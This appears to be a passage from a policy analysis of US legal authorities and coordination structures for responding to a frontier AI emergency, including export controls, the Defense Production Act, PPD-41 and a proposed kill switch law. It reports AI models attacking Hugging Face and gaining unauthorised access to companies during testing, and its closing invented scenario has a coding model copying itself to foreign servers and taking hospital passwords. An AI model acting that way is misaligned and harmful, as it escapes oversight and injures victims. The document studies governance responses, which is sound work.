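Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that the government then discovered that users could bypass the model's safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody, including Americans. They came back after the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic called the order "disproportionate" and warned that the same approach could stop every leading developer from releasing new models.

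A single department took a model off the market three days after its release. But an export order restricts who may access a model and does not require the developer to stop running it. In theory, a company whose American staff were testing a runaway model on the company's own computers could obey the order and continue the tests.

The other options also have limits. Most of the table comes from the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal survey that predates the June order.

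| Authority | What the government might do | Main limit in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Bar foreign access at once by sending the company a letter | Generally do not cover software already published for anyone to download |
| Defense Production Act | Demand information from developers, or put government orders for chips and computing power first | Officials normally use it to increase production, not to stop it |
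| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings that involve foreign countries or people | The emergency must arise largely abroad |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close or take over data centres, on a broad reading | No President has used it, and courts might reject that reading |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Sue over practices likely to injure consumers | Works one company and one case at a time |
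| Supply-chain laws | Exclude a company from government contracts | The model keeps running |

According to a commentary in Lawfare, courts would probably not accept the stretched readings of the second emergency statute and the Communications Act needed to make companies submit models for review. The commentary also describes the Defense Production Act as an unstable basis for this requirement. Those arguments concern a permanent scheme. A judge might be more willing to accept a one-week order issued while a model was loose, but officials cannot count on that.

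The Defense Production Act is the most interesting of these for a coordination group. It lets the President subpoena information, which could help if a developer refused to explain what its model had done. But the act's main powers are temporary, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so planners would need to confirm that Congress had kept them in force. Officials evidently still thought the act usable in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it to obtain Anthropic's technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, found that the statute's ambiguities "cut both ways". Hegseth was also threatening to make a company supply a model, which is very different from making it withdraw one.

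Exclusion from contracts is a weak threat against a large developer. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, while its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026. Court cases over the Pentagon's two supply-chain designations of Anthropic, neither of which concerned an emergency, had different outcomes. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal judge in California struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court upheld the other in September.

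Informal pressure may matter more than any of these laws. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after June no such request was really voluntary. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, a Pentagon official and member of the Super Intelligence Force, has since vowed to use export controls and other tools against AI companies that do not cooperate. A Cyber UCG backed by that threat could probably get most American developers to pause a model for a few days.

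The same threat could keep a developer from calling when it finds a worrying fault in its own model, because it has seen how quickly the government acted on another company's. The next company may also refuse to comply. Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but doubted that the government could compel the next developer to cooperate, S&P Global reported.

Congress could close the gap with the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu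 and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the announcement from Lieu's office. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) described the trigger as a covered incident, such as a loss of control. All three officials head departments or offices that would normally be in a Cyber UCG, so the group could supply the facts for the decision.

The Center for American Progress, which distrusts the present administration's motives, accepts that the executive branch may need temporary power to restrict a model. It wants the government to disclose any restriction, let courts review it and perhaps let Congress override it. The government could still act quickly under these safeguards if the review came after the order.

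The group's lack of this power is a serious weakness, but it is no reason to prefer a new AI body, because one created by the President would have to rely on the same statutes.

### An emergency without a culprit

The FBI leads threat response, and most of its methods depend on there being a culprit. If a model fails because of a bad update, there may be nobody to identify or arrest, and agents would have to wait for engineers to find the cause.

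This matters less than it seems, because the other work does not depend on the FBI's. CISA can help victims while FBI agents establish whether anyone interfered with the model, and the FBI can scale down once it is satisfied that nobody did. Investigators are needed at the start anyway, because an AI agent acting on its own and one following a hacker's hidden instructions could look identical to the victim.

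More awkwardly, the developer may be a suspect. President Trump's June order, published in the Federal Register, made AI-enabled break-ins a priority for prosecutors. Even if prosecutors are unlikely to charge a developer over an accident, the developer's lawyers may advise it to say little to the FBI, just when CISA needs to know how to stop the agent. PPD-41 provides no separate channel for technical facts, and its lead agencies must share what they learn.

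### When the developer is both victim and cause

Under PPD-41, responders should generally defer to the affected entity on informing the public. In July 2026, "affected entity" could have described two companies. Hugging Face had lost data. OpenAI was arguably affected too, because its own test environment had failed, but it was also where the attack came from. If the two had disagreed about when to go public, officials would have had no guidance from the directive on whom to follow.

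A developer has reasons to want delay, since it may face lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers. It may also be raising money. Anthropic filed documents for a proposed public sale of shares on 1 June, eleven days before the export order. The problem extends beyond one or two companies. As Cilluffo and Sellers noted, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had gained unauthorised access to three real companies during testing.

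The directive's exception for statements that serve a significant federal interest would cover most emergencies. But deferring to the company is a poor default, because the company has the strongest motive to stay silent and officials have to justify going against its wishes.

It would be better for the White House to add a short amendment specifying that an organisation whose own system may have caused the harm does not count as an affected entity for decisions about disclosure. The developer should still see a draft of any disclosure, because it may know which details would help others repeat the attack.

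### Experts with no assigned role

The people who best understand advanced models work at the companies that build them and at CAISI. The annex assigns neither a role in a significant cyber incident. It mentions NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only as the body that writes security standards for federal systems.

Officials could invite both the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AI developers, since a Cyber Unified Coordination Group must include every appropriate agency and may include companies. CAISI, which is part of NIST, would bring some useful experience, because Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release under earlier agreements. The Congressional Research Service noted, however, that such agreements did not cover every leading developer.

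Inviting an agency to join the group on the day of an emergency is a poor substitute for preparation. PPD-41 does not require the Commerce Department's surge plan to include anyone who can test a model, so the department could comply fully and still send an official with no experience of model failures.

Two little-used parts of the Defense Production Act could help, if they are in force. One lets the government train outside specialists and hold them in reserve for a national emergency, although no such unit is active. The other protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the President has approved. Such an agreement could let rival developers share information about dangerous AI behaviour or agree to pause.

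### Days against hours

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face for about three days, so a group that formed as quickly as the SolarWinds group might have met just as the attack was ending.

Agencies don't have to wait for a group, because PPD-41's division of labour applies as soon as an incident is reported. The group's later work, such as finding other victims, is still useful after the attack stops. The government can move faster, as the June export order showed, though that was one department acting alone on a model it already knew about.

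No committee will be fast enough to contain damage that spreads in minutes. Developers would need automatic limits on what their AI agents can do, and operators of hospitals or power stations would need a way to disconnect those agents. Officials could speed up the coordinated response that follows by agreeing in advance who meets and by keeping a duty officer at each agency who can start the call. The standing Cyber UCG in DHS's 2010 plan was closer to this arrangement than the temporary groups that replaced it.

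### Who would be in the room in late 2026

The agencies that would have to do this work have had a bad two years. Axios reported that by March 2026 CISA had lost at least a third of its staff and taken major budget cuts, and that its acting director had just moved to another job in DHS. The agency has since started to rebuild. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in November its current acting director, Nick Andersen, said about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance, with at least 600 more hires planned. Many of those people will need months before they can help much in an emergency. The President's nominee to run CISA, Mike LoSapio of the software company Palantir, faced opposition from both parties.

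The White House has been just as unsettled. On 19 November, it became public that Sean Cairncross was leaving as National Cyber Director after 15 months. Geller (2026) reported in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* that he had clashed with other officials over AI security. President Trump chose the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, to succeed Cairncross. Until the Senate confirms her, Jay Clayton is doing the job with Davies as his adviser, an arrangement first reported in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026).

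Clayton became Director of National Intelligence in August and also took over the White House's AI portfolio in October (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). In an AI emergency, he would therefore oversee intelligence support and lead the Super Intelligence Force, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult him before declaring a significant incident. Holding all three roles could let him settle disagreements between them quickly, but it could also make him a bottleneck. Consulting him would also lose much of its value if he had already committed himself to a position in another role.

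A former senior cyber official went further, telling Sabin that constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place". The White House rejects this, citing the Force and Davies's nomination. The critics were anonymous, but the vacancies and staff losses are undisputed.

These problems weaken any design, including a new AI agency, which would have to compete for the same recruits. They also strengthen the case for putting the design in writing. PPD-41 assigns tasks to agencies, so a new acting director at CISA inherits responsibility for asset response without having to negotiate for it.

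### Disaster and health emergencies as alternatives

The government could instead organise its response around the damage, using the National Response Framework and, if the President declares a disaster, the Stafford Act. If the danger is a disease, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can declare a public health emergency under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act.

| | Cyber UCG | National Response Framework | Public health emergency |
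|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A committee's order, two agencies' request, or a significant incident at a listed operator | None needed to start coordinating; a presidential declaration for Stafford Act aid | The Secretary finds that a disease or disorder presents an emergency, or that one otherwise exists |
| Powers | Only those its members already have | Under a Stafford Act declaration, the President can direct agencies and pay for relief | Emergency grants and contracts, and the loosening of some health rules |
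| Speed | Days to weeks in the known cases | Can start at once, before any declaration | One official's decision, for 90 days at a time |

The disaster framework is the best of the three for a blackout or a flood, whatever caused it. It would bring generators and shelter, but it has no special means of finding out whether the AI system responsible is still active. A health declaration could help hospitals through an outbreak that a criminal had prepared with a model's advice, but its wording fits an outbreak or an attack much better than a plan for one. The FBI would therefore probably have to deal with the planning stage under its ordinary powers.

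Neither alternative lets officials withdraw a model. They are more useful as partners to an AI group than as replacements for it. The group could combine with the health agencies, much as a Cyber UCG does with disaster responders.

### A sketch of an AI coordination group

In one hypothetical arrangement, which no agency has proposed, the President would amend PPD-41 so that the same group could respond to a cyber incident or an AI event. The amendment would also add a line of effort and set a stricter rule on when the group meets.

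| Line of effort | Lead | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Model response | CAISI, with the NSA's help on hacking abilities | Find out what the model can do, where copies are running and whether anyone can stop them |
| Threat response | FBI | Establish whether a person or government is behind the event, and pursue them if so |
| Asset response | CISA | Help victims and warn organisations at risk |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Look for foreign involvement and for copies abroad |
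| Damage to services and health | The sector agency concerned | Keep essential services going |

The developer would attend, because it has most of the evidence, but would leave while officials discussed disclosure or restrictions on its model. Outside testers with security clearances would check the developer's account of containment. CAISI needs a separate rule because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issues export orders, and a developer might fear that whatever it told CAISI would lead to a ban. The amendment could bar CAISI from passing on a developer's voluntary disclosures for use in such orders unless the developer had withheld something important. CIRCIA sets a precedent by limiting how regulators can use companies' reports.

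The group would have to meet within 12 hours if any agency learned that:

- a developer could not account for every copy of a model above the NSA's threshold for hacking ability;
- one model had failed in two or more critical infrastructure sectors on the same day;
- somebody was acting on a model's help to prepare a weapon that could cause mass casualties.

The directors of CISA and CAISI would decide whether the facts met the conditions. If they disagreed, the group would meet. If both decided the facts did not meet the conditions, they would have to record why, which PPD-41 does not require. These conditions are narrower than the adapted definition of a significant AI event, so officials could still convene the group by order or request in less clear cases.

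The group would dissolve only when outside testers had confirmed that the danger was contained, the agencies had warned every known victim, and one agency could handle the remaining work. After 30 days, its members would have to renew it in writing. Victims would contribute to the final review and receive a copy.

The August framework may already include some of this, but the White House had not published it by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

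### The first 72 hours of an invented case

Suppose that at 6 a.m. on a Saturday, an engineer at an American AI company discovers that an unreleased coding model has copied itself to rented servers in Virginia and in an Asian country. The coordination group sketched earlier is in place, but Congress has passed no new law.

| Hour | What happens | Where it still fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The engineer raises the alarm. The copying began nine days earlier | The company's own monitoring missed it, and no rule about federal agencies could have made up for that |
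| 9 | After a long discussion with its lawyers, the company calls CAISI | The company had no federal duty to call so soon |
| 16 | The group meets by video. The NSA has never tested this model, so the two directors assume that it is above the threshold because an earlier version was | The trigger depended on a guess about an internal model |
| 20 | The Virginia cloud company copies the disks for the FBI and shuts its servers. Nobody answers at the Asian company | The group has no authority abroad and has to ask a foreign government for help |
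| 30 | Logs show that the model took passwords from a hospital chain, and CISA warns the hospitals. The developer wants silence until Wednesday. It leaves the call, and officials announce the incident that evening | The warning reaches only the victims who appear in the developer's logs |
| 44 | CAISI's testers want the developer to withdraw a related model that millions of people use. The developer refuses because the evidence is thin | No member has a clear power to order a withdrawal |
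| 52 | The developer gives in after a call from the White House | Officials relied on pressure, with no published standard and no court to check them |
| 68 | The Asian company shuts its servers | Nobody can rule out a third copy |

By 6 a.m. on Tuesday the group is still meeting, because the testers cannot confirm that the danger is contained. The FBI has found no sign of an outsider and has reduced its team. Under the present directive, CAISI would have had no assigned role, and the developer could have stayed in the meeting while officials discussed whether to tell the public.

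The Kill Switch Act might have settled the argument at hour 44 if the testers' evidence had satisfied the Secretary of Homeland Security. It would not have shortened the nine days before the engineer noticed, or given the Secretary authority over the servers in Asia.
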